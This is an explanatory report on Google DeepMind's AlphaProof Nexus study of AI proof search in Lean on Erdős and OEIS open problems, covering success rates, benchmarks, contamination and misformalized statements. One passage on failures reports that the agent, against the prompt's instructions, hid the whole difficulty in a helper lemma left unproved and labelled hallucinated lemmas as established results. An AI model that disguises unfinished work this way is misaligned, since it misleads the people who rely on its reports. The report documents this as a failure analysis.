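# AI-Driven Formal Proof Search on Open Mathematical Problems: The AlphaProof Nexus Study

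## What the paper did, and how a computer checks a proof

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs and writes them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, do most of the searching. A model writes part of a proof, Lean returns either errors or a list of what remains unproved, and the model revises. Earlier systems of this kind became known for solving competition problems, which have known solutions. Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Nexus on problems that mathematicians had recorded as unsolved.

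*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and presents the study as the first large-scale test of whether formal proof search can solve open problems. The most capable agent settled 9 of 353 Erdős problem statements, drawn from questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work that lists number sequences and unproved conjectures about them. The Erdős results cost a few hundred dollars of computing per problem. A much simpler agent, tested afterwards, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. Mathematicians and physicists have also used the system in their own projects, in fields from algebraic geometry to quantum optics.

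The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 21 May 2026 and revised it on 8 June. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 8 October. Some accounts wrongly date the preprint to October. In the five months between the preprint and the journal article, other AI companies published proofs of more important results. *KI in der Mathematik* (2026), by Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, is a set of expert comments that the Science Media Center Germany gathered for the journal publication. In it, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich describes the paper as an interesting data point for May 2026 and as clearly less significant than what OpenAI and Anthropic released later in the year. This report quotes the paper's figures from the 21 May version. The headline counts, 9 of 353 and 44 of 492, are the same in the journal version, according to *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* by Zhang Jiaxin (2026), a Chinese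 newspaper report on the *Science* article.

The paper has twenty authors. George Tsoukalas, Anton Kovsharov, Sergey Shirobokov and Swarat Chaudhuri contributed equally, and Chaudhuri led the project. Another co-author, Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, was the first research mathematician to work with the system. He picked suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write the proofs up in ordinary language, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. Two of the nine Erdős questions date from 1970, according to the same announcement.

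Google DeepMind has put the Lean proofs in a public repository, so anyone with a copy of Lean can recheck them. Outsiders cannot rerun the search that produced them because the company has not released the system. They could still build a version of the simple agent, which needs little more than a commercial LLM and Lean, since the paper includes its pseudocode and full prompt.

### Why a proof in words is expensive to check

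A single false step invalidates a proof, and an LLM writes false steps in the same confident prose as true ones. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a beginner may write m = 2a because m is even and n = 2a because n is even, then conclude that m + n = 4a. Either equation is fine alone, but using the same a in both assumes that m and n are equal. The argument therefore "proves" that the sum is always a multiple of four, which 2 + 4 = 6 refutes. The mistake is easy to spot in a one-line argument, but finding one like it deep inside a long number theory proof takes a specialist who reconstructs each step the text skips.

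Specialists who can check research proofs are scarce, and they work slowly. In June 2026, the First Proof initiative, a group of mathematicians who test AI on unpublished research problems, published the results of its second round. Four AI systems attempted ten problems, and the best solved six. Aarhus University reports that grading the answers blind, at most forty in all, took about thirty expert referees. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on 845 statements. If the agent had written in prose, an expert would have had to read every purported proof, including the wrong ones.

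Lean checks formal proofs and rejects the attempts that fail, which takes some computer time, and people read the ones that pass. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe formal verification as a filter for deciding which proofs deserve human review. Experts still have to review the proofs that pass, but they judge whether the theorem is the right one and what it is worth instead of checking whether the logic holds.

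### A Lean proof, line by line

Lean is a proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code, and compiling the code checks the proof. Here is the fact about even numbers in Lean, with a four-line proof.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℕ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℕ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℕ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
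  use a + b
  omega
```

The part before `by` is the statement. It takes two natural numbers, m and n, and two hypotheses, `hm` and `hn`, which are that m and n are each twice some number (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). The conclusion, after the colon, is that m + n = 2c for some number c. The four lines after `by` are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that performs one step of reasoning.

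Tactics act on goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved at a given point in the file, together with the facts available for proving it. Lean displays the current goal after every line, so a person or a language model can see what is left to prove.

| After this line | Facts available | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `by` | `hm` and `hn`, as stated | ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c |
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | m = 2 * a; `hn` | ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c |
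| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | m = 2 * a; n = 2 * b | ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c |
| `use a + b` | m = 2 * a; n = 2 * b | m + n = 2 * (a + b) |
| `omega` | | nothing |

The first two lines name the numbers whose existence the hypotheses assert. The third line contains the only idea in the proof, which is to use a + b as the number c. This turns a claim about existence into an equation, which the tactic `omega`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, then proves. The beginner's mistake fails in Lean because, if the second line reuses the letter a, Lean treats the new a as a different number from the old one, and no tactic can then prove that m + n = 4a.

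Tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to decide whether a proof is correct. The tactics assemble one long formal expression that spells out the whole argument, and the kernel, a small core of Lean, checks that expression against the rules of logic. If `omega` produced an invalid argument, the kernel would reject it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the strength of machine-checked mathematics to this small trusted core. The kernel checks a language model's guess in the same way as a professor's proof, which makes it convenient for AI.

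If we replace the last line, `omega`, with `sorry`, the file still compiles, with a warning. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and it makes Lean accept the current goal, here m + n = 2 * (a + b), without proof. The theorem is still unproved, but the file records a plan and the exact statement left to prove. AlphaProof Nexus works on files like this, called proof sketches, which have the target theorem at the top and gaps marked by `sorry`.

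A sketch can compile even if its gaps are impossible to fill. If the third line had been `use a * b`, with `sorry` underneath, Lean would still accept the sketch, although the remaining goal, m + n = 2 * (a * b), is false for m = 2 and n = 4. If `omega` were put back in place of `sorry`, Lean would report an error on that line. A search that writes sketches therefore has to fill gaps and also find out early which ones can't be filled.

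The first line of the file imports Mathlib, the large library of definitions and proved theorems built by Lean's users. This example hardly needs the library, but a research proof relies on it constantly, because any standard theorem missing from it must be proved from scratch. According to a feature in Nature, the main drawback of the approach is that only a limited range of mathematics can so far be written in Lean. The results of Tsoukalas and colleagues fit this pattern, with successes clustered in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems tend to break into manageable pieces.

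### Stating, translating and searching

News that an AI has "proved something in Lean" can refer to quite different work, because people use Lean for three tasks.

One use of Lean is to state a problem. The author writes everything up to `by` and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. An open problem in Lean is a file of this kind, and the 353 Erdős statements came from a public repository of them, Formal Conjectures. If the statement contains a mistake, a later proof may not solve the intended problem. Without the "2 *" in its conclusion, the example theorem would assert only that m + n equals some number, and the kernel would accept a proof of that. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, centers on the point that a checked proof does not by itself show that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is a new contribution.

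Another is to translate an existing proof. A human or machine already has the argument in words, and it has to be spelled out until the kernel accepts it. Nature gives the example of Math, Inc., a Californian start-up whose AI translator helped speed up the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work. Translation adds certainty and sometimes reveals a gap in the proof. AI translation is usually called autoformalization, a term that can mislead because writers apply it both to statements and to whole proofs. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) define it broadly as the automatic translation of informal mathematics into formal mathematics. They distinguish it from theorem proving, where a system receives a formal statement and has to produce the proof.

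AlphaProof Nexus does the third task, which is to search in Lean for a proof that nobody has. It starts from a formal statement ending in `sorry` and stops when no `sorry` is left or the budget runs out. The Lean compiler checks each edit, and its output guides the next one. Mathematicians usually have an argument in words before they formalize it, if they formalize it at all, but here the formal proof came first. Members of the team later wrote ordinary-language versions for some of the main results, partly from drafts that an AI agent supplied. Schmitt calls the publication of both forms exemplary.

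### Earlier systems

The method draws on two lines of earlier work. The first began in 2020 with GPT-f, with which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI showed that a language model could write proof steps that a formal checker accepts. In 2022 *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, by Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues, used an informal proof to guide a formal outline, and automatic provers filled the outline's gaps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof then added reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains its design as an adaptation of AlphaZero, the company's program for chess, shogi and Go, with goals in place of board positions and tactics in place of moves. The network first learned to imitate human steps from libraries such as Mathlib, then practised on a large stock of problems that an AI had translated into Lean.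 When a tactic splits a goal into several, all of them need proofs, so the search turns first to the one that looks hardest. Nature Asia (2025), covering the AlphaProof paper published in *Nature* that November, reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the score of a silver medallist. The second line is evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidates, varies the better ones and discards the rest. FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, applied this to short computer programs that a language model wrote and an automatic evaluator scored, and AlphaEvolve extended it to larger programs in 2025. AlphaProof Nexus in its fullest form combines the two lines, with proof sketches as the candidates. The combination needed one addition, because a program can have a numerical score, such as its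 running time, whereas for an unfinished proof Lean can report only whether the file compiles and which goals are still open.

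## Choosing open problems and reading the success rate

AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean statement, so the team could attempt only open problems that someone had already formalized or that an AI could formalize. They used other people's formalizations of the Erdős problems and had Gemini, Google's language model, choose the OEIS conjectures and write the Lean statements for them.

### How the team assembled the two test sets

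Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began cataloguing Erdős's problems on a public website in 2023. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counted 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved. Google DeepMind maintains the repository Formal Conjectures, which includes some of these problems and many from other sources. In *Formal Conjectures* (May 2026), Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues reported that the repository held 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 were open conjectures and the rest were solved problems or supporting material.

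Tsoukalas and colleagues took all 353 Erdős statements that the repository held in early February 2026, so they could not have favored problems that looked easy. They ran the full-featured agent on each one until it found a proof or had used up 3,000 episodes, an episode being one working session of the language model on a proof. But the team acknowledges that the repository itself is a biased sample, because contributors tend to formalize problems that they can state with Mathlib's existing definitions.

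The 353 statements also come from fewer than 353 problems, because one problem can supply several statements through its separate parts or through the weaker and stronger variants in the commentary on Bloom's site. Some statements overlap. Problem 12, for example, has several questions about the same kind of set, and a positive answer to the second implies a positive answer to the first. The agent proved both independently, and they count as two of the nine successes. The nine statements come from seven numbered problems.

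The OEIS set began with 2,649 open conjectures. The team prompted Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then wrote them in Lean. The team removed eight that were incompatible with a newer version of Lean, leaving 492. Excluding famous problems and favoring those suited to automation should both raise the success rate, so the result applies to conjectures like these, not to the OEIS as a whole.

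A typical conjecture in the set is easy to state. One concerns the sequence whose nth term is the sum of the remainders when 1², 2², ..., n² are each divided by n. For n = 5 the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, so the term is 10. In 2025 Aspen Meissner conjectured that the nth term never exceeds (n² − 1)/2, which is 12 for n = 5. Conjectures with short statements can still need long proofs. In 2026 one of Anthropic's Claude models proved this one, at a cost of $86, using Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, which are standard but advanced tools of number theory.

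That proof comes from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which later tested the same 492 conjectures and also examined their origins. They have 127 proposers, but one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the OEIS entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski concludes that most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. An unsolved conjecture in this set may therefore be one that nobody has seriously tried to prove.

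### Why the failures matter

The agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%) and 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures (8.9%). A mathematician deciding whether to try the agent on a problem needs the totals as well as the number of proofs, because the number of proofs alone doesn't show how often the agent fails.

Most news reports of AI proofs omit the number of problems attempted. In April 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, Tao observes that most of the evidence on what AI can do in mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often do not disclose how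 many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

The study by Tsoukalas and colleagues accounts well for failures on its two test sets. The team fixed both sets before running the agent, and the published success rates cover every problem in them. The team's joint projects with mathematicians are harder to judge, because for most of them the paper describes what worked without listing everything the team tried. Algebraic geometry is an exception, where the agent attempted eight problems, four of them open, and solved two of the open ones. The published evidence for the OEIS result also has a small gap, since Adamczewski found only 38 of the 44 reported proofs in the team's public repository.

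The simple agent's total is also unknown, because the team tested it on only the nine Erdős statements that the full-featured agent had solved. It might have solved some of the other 344.

The paper gives the cost of each successful Erdős proof but no total for the run over all 353 statements, which the team calls a significant computational investment. The figure of a few hundred dollars per problem therefore applies to problems already known to be within reach. Someone starting with a list of open problems would also have to pay for the failed attempts.

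Human steering is a minor concern in the two large runs, because the agent received a Lean file and a general prompt, and nobody suggested ideas for the proofs. People did affect what it was proving. In two Erdős problems the word "density" was ambiguous, and after the agent proved one reading, people amended the statement and the agent solved the new version too. Mathematicians were much more involved in the joint projects.

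Contamination is the hardest to rule out, because a problem can be listed as open after somebody has solved it. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by finding existing solutions. Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089. Tsoukalas and colleagues reviewed their OEIS successes by hand to confirm that nobody had proved them before. Working in Lean also helps a little, because the agent can't just cite a paper and has to write out every step that Mathlib lacks, but it could still be reproducing an argument from its training data.

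In some cases, it is unclear whether a solution counts as contaminated. After the team shared its solutions to problem 12, it turned out that a minor change to the construction in Erdős and Sárközy's original 1970 paper would have answered both questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in a new way, as much legitimate research does. They add that it can be hard to tell where a given solution lies.

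### A harder set of Erdős problems

Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark to address Tao's objections and one of their own, that nobody had systematically compared different AI models on the same open problems. Bloom had previously criticized the use of the Erdős list to measure AI progress because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website popularized them, and could be solved with simple changes to well-known techniques. Exceptions included the unit distance conjecture (problem 90), which was famous in its field. Bloom roughly estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the caliber wanted for the benchmark.

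Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult of the problems still open that month. He included only problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced them. The choice is personal, as Bloom says, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), a favorite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. The result was 68 Lean statements, 50 of them from Formal Conjectures.

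Five models each made one attempt at every statement and could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two statements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

| | AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős statements | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Open as of | February 2026 | August 2026 |
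| Basis of selection | Everything in Formal Conjectures | Bloom's judgment of interest and difficulty |
| Number of statements | 353 | 68 |
| Limit per statement | 3,000 episodes | $300 and 72 hours |
| Solved | 9 (2.5%) | GPT-6 Astra: 2 (3%); four other models: 0 |

A success rate depends on the mix of problems as well as on the system, so rates of 2.5% and 3% don't establish nearly equal performance. Suppose a tenth of a large collection consists of neglected, approachable problems, and an agent solves a quarter of those and nothing else. It scores 2.5% on the whole collection but would score zero on a list of only the other problems.

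Problem 138 appears in both tests, in different forms. It concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that every coloring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colors includes k equally spaced numbers of the same color. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. Erdős posed this question, but as a variant of the main problem. The main problem on Bloom's list is the conjecture that the kth root of W(k) grows without limit, which means that W(k) eventually outgrows every exponential function, such as 1000ᵏ. The variant requires much less growth, since even k² has gaps that grow without limit (3, 5, 7, 9 and so on).

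The two tests also used models from different periods. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, about half a year before the benchmark run. With only 68 statements, one more solution raises the score by 1.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra solved a third problem during the run, but the solution did not count because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit.

That third problem, number 1 on the list, dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, ..., 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets with N below that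 fraction of 2ⁿ.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and modified agents. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five in only one of three tries each, so a model's score from a single attempt at each problem depends partly on luck.

Others have since solved more of the 68 problems. By 29 October 2026, 17 (25%) had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many came from a release of over 700 proofs on 6 October, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. The 25% combines the results of everyone who tried, with no common budget, so it is not comparable to the 3%.

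### Newer models on the same 492 conjectures

The OEIS statements allow a closer comparison, because Adamczewski reused all 492 and let newer models attempt them with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 (9%). For all four systems, resolving a conjecture meant either proving or disproving it.

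The agents in this test were much simpler than the full-featured AlphaProof Nexus. Each consisted of one model working in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed the remaining budget. Successful proofs cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. The AlphaProof Nexus team told Adamczewski that its own average was roughly $10. Neither access to the mathematical literature nor a more elaborate agent made a difference to the results.

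Adamczewski takes the result as a sign that a capable model with simple tools may do better than an elaborate search. The test can't establish this, because it also used newer models. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 about three. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the simple agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set.

The numerators are not quite comparable either. People checked that the 44 conjectures matched what their proposers meant, but nobody has done this for the 147. Adamczewski expects some of the 492 statements to contain mistakes, and the faulty ones to be easier to resolve. Running a second proof checker on Claude Opus 4.8's submissions also lowered its total from 147 to 144. But errors on this scale would hardly explain a score three times as high.

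Each tenfold increase in spending adds about ten percentage points to the success rate, so returns diminish. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44% with the spending limit raised to $200.

Claude Fable 5 solved none of Bloom's 68 problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored within about a point of it on the OEIS subset, also solved none. In both tests, the models worked alone and had to produce a complete Lean proof or disproof. The gap between 44% on the OEIS subset and zero on Bloom's problems comes mainly from the choice of problems, and is far larger than the differences between the leading models on either test.

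### A test with known answers

A failure on an open problem is hard to interpret because the problem may need decades of new theory or may be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. The First Proof initiative avoids this uncertainty by using research problems that its contributors have already solved but not published. In the June round, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade for at least one system. In the third round, in October, the best system solved nine of ten, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven at a total cost of $36, according to First Proof (2026).

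These scores are far higher than 2.5% or 3%, partly because the problems were known to be within reach. Those in the third round all had solutions of at most twelve pages. The systems could also write their proofs in ordinary language instead of formalizing them, but thirty experts had to meet for two days to grade the answers.

### Which fields suit the method

The test sets partly explain why the successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization. Erdős worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics, and the OEIS conjectures are about sequences of whole numbers, so the two large runs could hardly have produced successes in, say, topology. The optimization result came from a separate project. The study therefore provides no fair comparison of success rates between fields. Still, the team's two reasons for the pattern are plausible.

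One factor in choosing problems is how much of the relevant mathematics Mathlib covers. A statement about whole numbers, sets or graphs needs few definitions, and the library already has most of the basic theorems that a proof is likely to use. When a proof depends on something missing, the formal version can be far longer. Epoch AI reports that an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed for one deep result that the paper could cite but the formalizers had to prove from first principles. A search that works only in Lean may never find such a proof, even if the model could have found the argument in words.

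The other reason is that problems in these fields often split into small goals. The agent's solution to problem 12 builds an infinite set from separate blocks. The agent then has to show that no forbidden combination occurs within a block, that none occurs across blocks, and that the set is dense enough. It can work on each of these goals while the others remain as `sorry`, and Lean checks each proof as soon as the agent writes it.

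The failures show what happens when a problem doesn't split into smaller parts. The team examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of unsolved problems. Often, despite instructions in the prompt not to, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma that restated the target theorem in slightly different words, and had left that lemma as a `sorry`. In other cases, the unproved lemma was labelled as an established result, but the team checked these lemmas and found that they were hallucinations.

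Breaking a problem up is often the hard part for people too. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them. Formal search has the best chance when the useful intermediate statements are fairly easy to guess and Lean can quickly check attempted proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that their agents still could not solve most Erdős problems, and that problems requiring extensive new theory were even further out of reach.

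## Writing the problem in Lean and testing the statement

Every run of AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states the problem. If the statement doesn't match what the mathematician who posed the problem meant, it is a misformalization, and a valid proof of it proves the wrong theorem.

### The input file for problem 125

Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The file below is equivalent to the one Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the agent, but it leaves out the header and explanatory comments. It also names the two sets of numbers A and B, while the original writes them out inside the theorem.

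```lean
namespace Erdos125

def A : Set ℕ := {x | (digits 3 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}}
def B : Set ℕ := {x | (digits 4 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}}

-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      default
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The two definitions and the claim after the symbol ↔ contain the mathematics. In the definition of A, `digits 3 x` lists the base-3 digits of x, `toFinset` turns the list into a set, and `⊆ {0, 1}` requires every digit to be 0 or 1, so A = {0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, ...}. The next line defines B the same way in base 4, so B = {0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, ...}.

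The plus sign between the two sets forms their sumset, A + B, which contains every sum of a member of A and a member of B. For example, 35 is in the sumset because it equals 31 + 4. The sumset contains every number from 0 to 61. The first gaps are 62 and 63, because A has no members between 40 and 81, B has none between 21 and 64, and 40 + 21 is only 61. Small cases are misleading here because they suggest that the sumset contains nearly every number. The last part, `0 < (A + B).lowerDensity`, is the claim that A + B has positive lower density, a measure of how much of the number line a set fills.

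Nobody knew whether the claim was true, so the file contains the placeholder `default`, which the agent replaces with True or False. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", so proving "True ↔ claim" amounts to proving the claim, and proving "False ↔ claim" amounts to disproving it. For problem 125, the agent answered False.

The markers show what the agent may change. Between the first pair of EVOLVE-BLOCK markers it can add definitions and helper lemmas, and between the second pair it can replace `sorry` with proof steps. The EVOLVE-VALUE markers enclose an expression whose value it can choose. Everything else, including the two digit sets and the density claim, has to stay as it is. Lean ignores the markers because they are comments, so AlphaProof Nexus has to enforce the restriction.

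A value can also be a number or a function. In an optimization project, the team put an algorithm's learning schedule between EVOLVE-VALUE markers, and the agent searched for a better schedule and a proof about it at the same time.

A person still has to check the value the agent chose. *Formal Conjectures* points out that Lean can confirm that an answer leads to a valid proof, but not that the answer is meaningful. For instance, if the agent copied the density claim into the answer slot, the theorem would become "claim ↔ claim", which is easy to prove but doesn't answer the question.

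The repository's maintainers have since dropped this format for yes-or-no questions. They now state the claim directly, and a solver proves either the claim or its negation. One reason was that the position of the answer slot could change the question. Problem 274 asks whether any group (a type of algebraic structure) has a certain kind of covering. An early Lean version introduced the group before the answer slot, so one answer had to be right for every group. If some groups had such a covering and others did not, neither True nor False would have been provable.

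The input file contains the theorem and any definitions and library imports it needs. The user can also supply background in ordinary language, such as notes on the problem, and further domain knowledge written in Lean.

### Three kinds of density

A set's natural density measures how much of the number line the set fills. We count the set's members from 1 to N and divide by N. If this share approaches a single value as N grows, that value is the natural density. The even numbers have natural density 1/2.

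For some sets the share never approaches a limit. One example is the set of numbers that begin with the digit 1 (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199, and so on).

| N | Members from 1 to N | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| 99 | 11 | 11.1% |
| 199 | 111 | 55.8% |
| 999 | 111 | 11.1% |
| 1,999 | 1,111 | 55.6% |

The share keeps swinging between 1/9 and about 5/9, so the set has no natural density. Its lower density is 1/9 and its upper density is 5/9. The lower density is the limit inferior of the share, the lowest level it keeps returning to, and the upper density is the limit superior, the highest such level. Both exist for every set, but the natural density exists only when they are equal. Hegyvári (2019) gives these definitions and calls the natural density "asymptotic density".

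"Positive density" can therefore mean three things. Positive natural density requires the share to settle at a value above zero. Positive lower density requires it to stay above some fixed positive level from some point on, and positive upper density only requires it to exceed such a level infinitely often. The numbers that start with 1 have positive lower and upper density but no natural density.

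### How the agent exposed two ambiguous questions

The two Erdős problems with an ambiguous "density" were problem 125 and the first part of problem 741. The agent first solved both for natural density, and its proofs drew attention to the ambiguity. The amended versions specify "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in problem 741, and the agent solved these too.

The amendment to problem 125 made a negative answer harder to prove. Under the natural-density reading, it would be enough to show that the share of numbers up to N that lie in A + B has no limit as N grows, even if that share always stayed above one half. The agent later proved that the lower density is zero, which means the share comes arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily large N. This also answers the earlier version, because a set with positive natural density has positive lower density. The proof leaves the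 upper density undetermined. Either the share tends to zero, or it repeatedly rises above some fixed positive level and A + B has no natural density.

The first part of problem 741 concerns a set A for which A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has positive density. Erdős asked whether A can always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the documentation page for the Lean statements, calls the natural-density version a literal reading and credits the company's agent with disproving it. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that such a split always exists for that version.

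| Meaning of "positive density" in 741(i) | Is a suitable split always possible? |
|---|---|
| Natural density | No |
| Upper density | Yes |
| Lower density | Open |

Adamczewski and Bloom list the lower-density version as still open. None of the three answers follows directly from another, because density appears in both the assumption and the conclusion. Moving from upper to lower density, for example, strengthens both.

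Tsoukalas and colleagues count the upper-density result among their nine successes. Bloom's reading is plausible and came from outside the team, but three readings also give an agent three chances to produce an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore say that problem 741 required interpretation, while they place problem 125 among the unambiguously resolved problems. A similar mismatch arose in one of the joint projects, where the agent first solved a real-valued version of a question that the mathematician Ben Green had intended for complex-valued functions.

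### Testing the OEIS definitions

Gemini wrote the 492 OEIS statements, and checking every one by hand would have taken a lot of expert time, so the team added an automatic safeguard. An OEIS entry lists the first terms of its sequence. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" establishing that the Lean definition produces those terms.

Sequence A051293 counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, ..., n} whose members have an integer average. For n = 3, five of the seven nonempty subsets qualify: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The other two, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, have averages of 1.5 and 2.5. The sequence begins 1, 2, 5. A Lean definition with three test lemmas could look like this.

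```lean
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    (fun S => S.Nonempty ∧ S.card ∣ ∑ x ∈ S, x)).card

theorem a_one : a 1 = 1 := by sorry
theorem a_two : a 2 = 2 := by sorry
theorem a_three : a 3 = 5 := by sorry
```

The definition counts the nonempty subsets S of the numbers from 1 to n whose size divides the sum of their elements. If the author forgets `S.Nonempty`, the empty set also counts, because its size and sum are both 0 and in Lean 0 divides 0. The sequence then begins 2, 3, 6, so the first test lemma is false and the agent can't prove it.

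Checking a few terms doesn't catch every wrong definition. If the author confused the average with the median, the first three terms would be correct and the error would first appear at n = 4.

| n | Correct definition | Empty set included | Median instead of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Test lemmas also do not check whether the conjecture itself is stated correctly. The conjecture for A051293 is an approximation formula with correction terms 1/n, 3/n², 13/n³, 75/n⁴ and 541/n⁵, and an error that shrinks faster than 1/n⁵. If the Lean statement required the error to shrink only faster than 1/n⁴, any other number could replace 541 without affecting whether the statement is true. Every test lemma would still hold despite this mistake.

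After each Erdős proof, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem. They also reviewed the solved OEIS conjectures by hand. Reviewing only solved statements saves work and focuses on those most likely to contain mistakes, because a faulty statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. However, nobody reviews a statement if an error has made it too hard for the agent to prove.

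Adamczewski reports that the review found no misformalizations among the 44 solved conjectures, but the other 448 may be less reliable. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the 44 as proofs that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and new, so the total may already exclude some faulty ones. The second checker that Adamczewski ran on Claude Opus 4.8's solutions rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. He still considers conjectures about integer sequences relatively safe to formalize, because most involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, while statements in other fields can depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions.

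### How often formal statements are wrong

The best recent figures come from the Formal Conjectures repository. Its maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | The Lean version omits a condition that the source includes |
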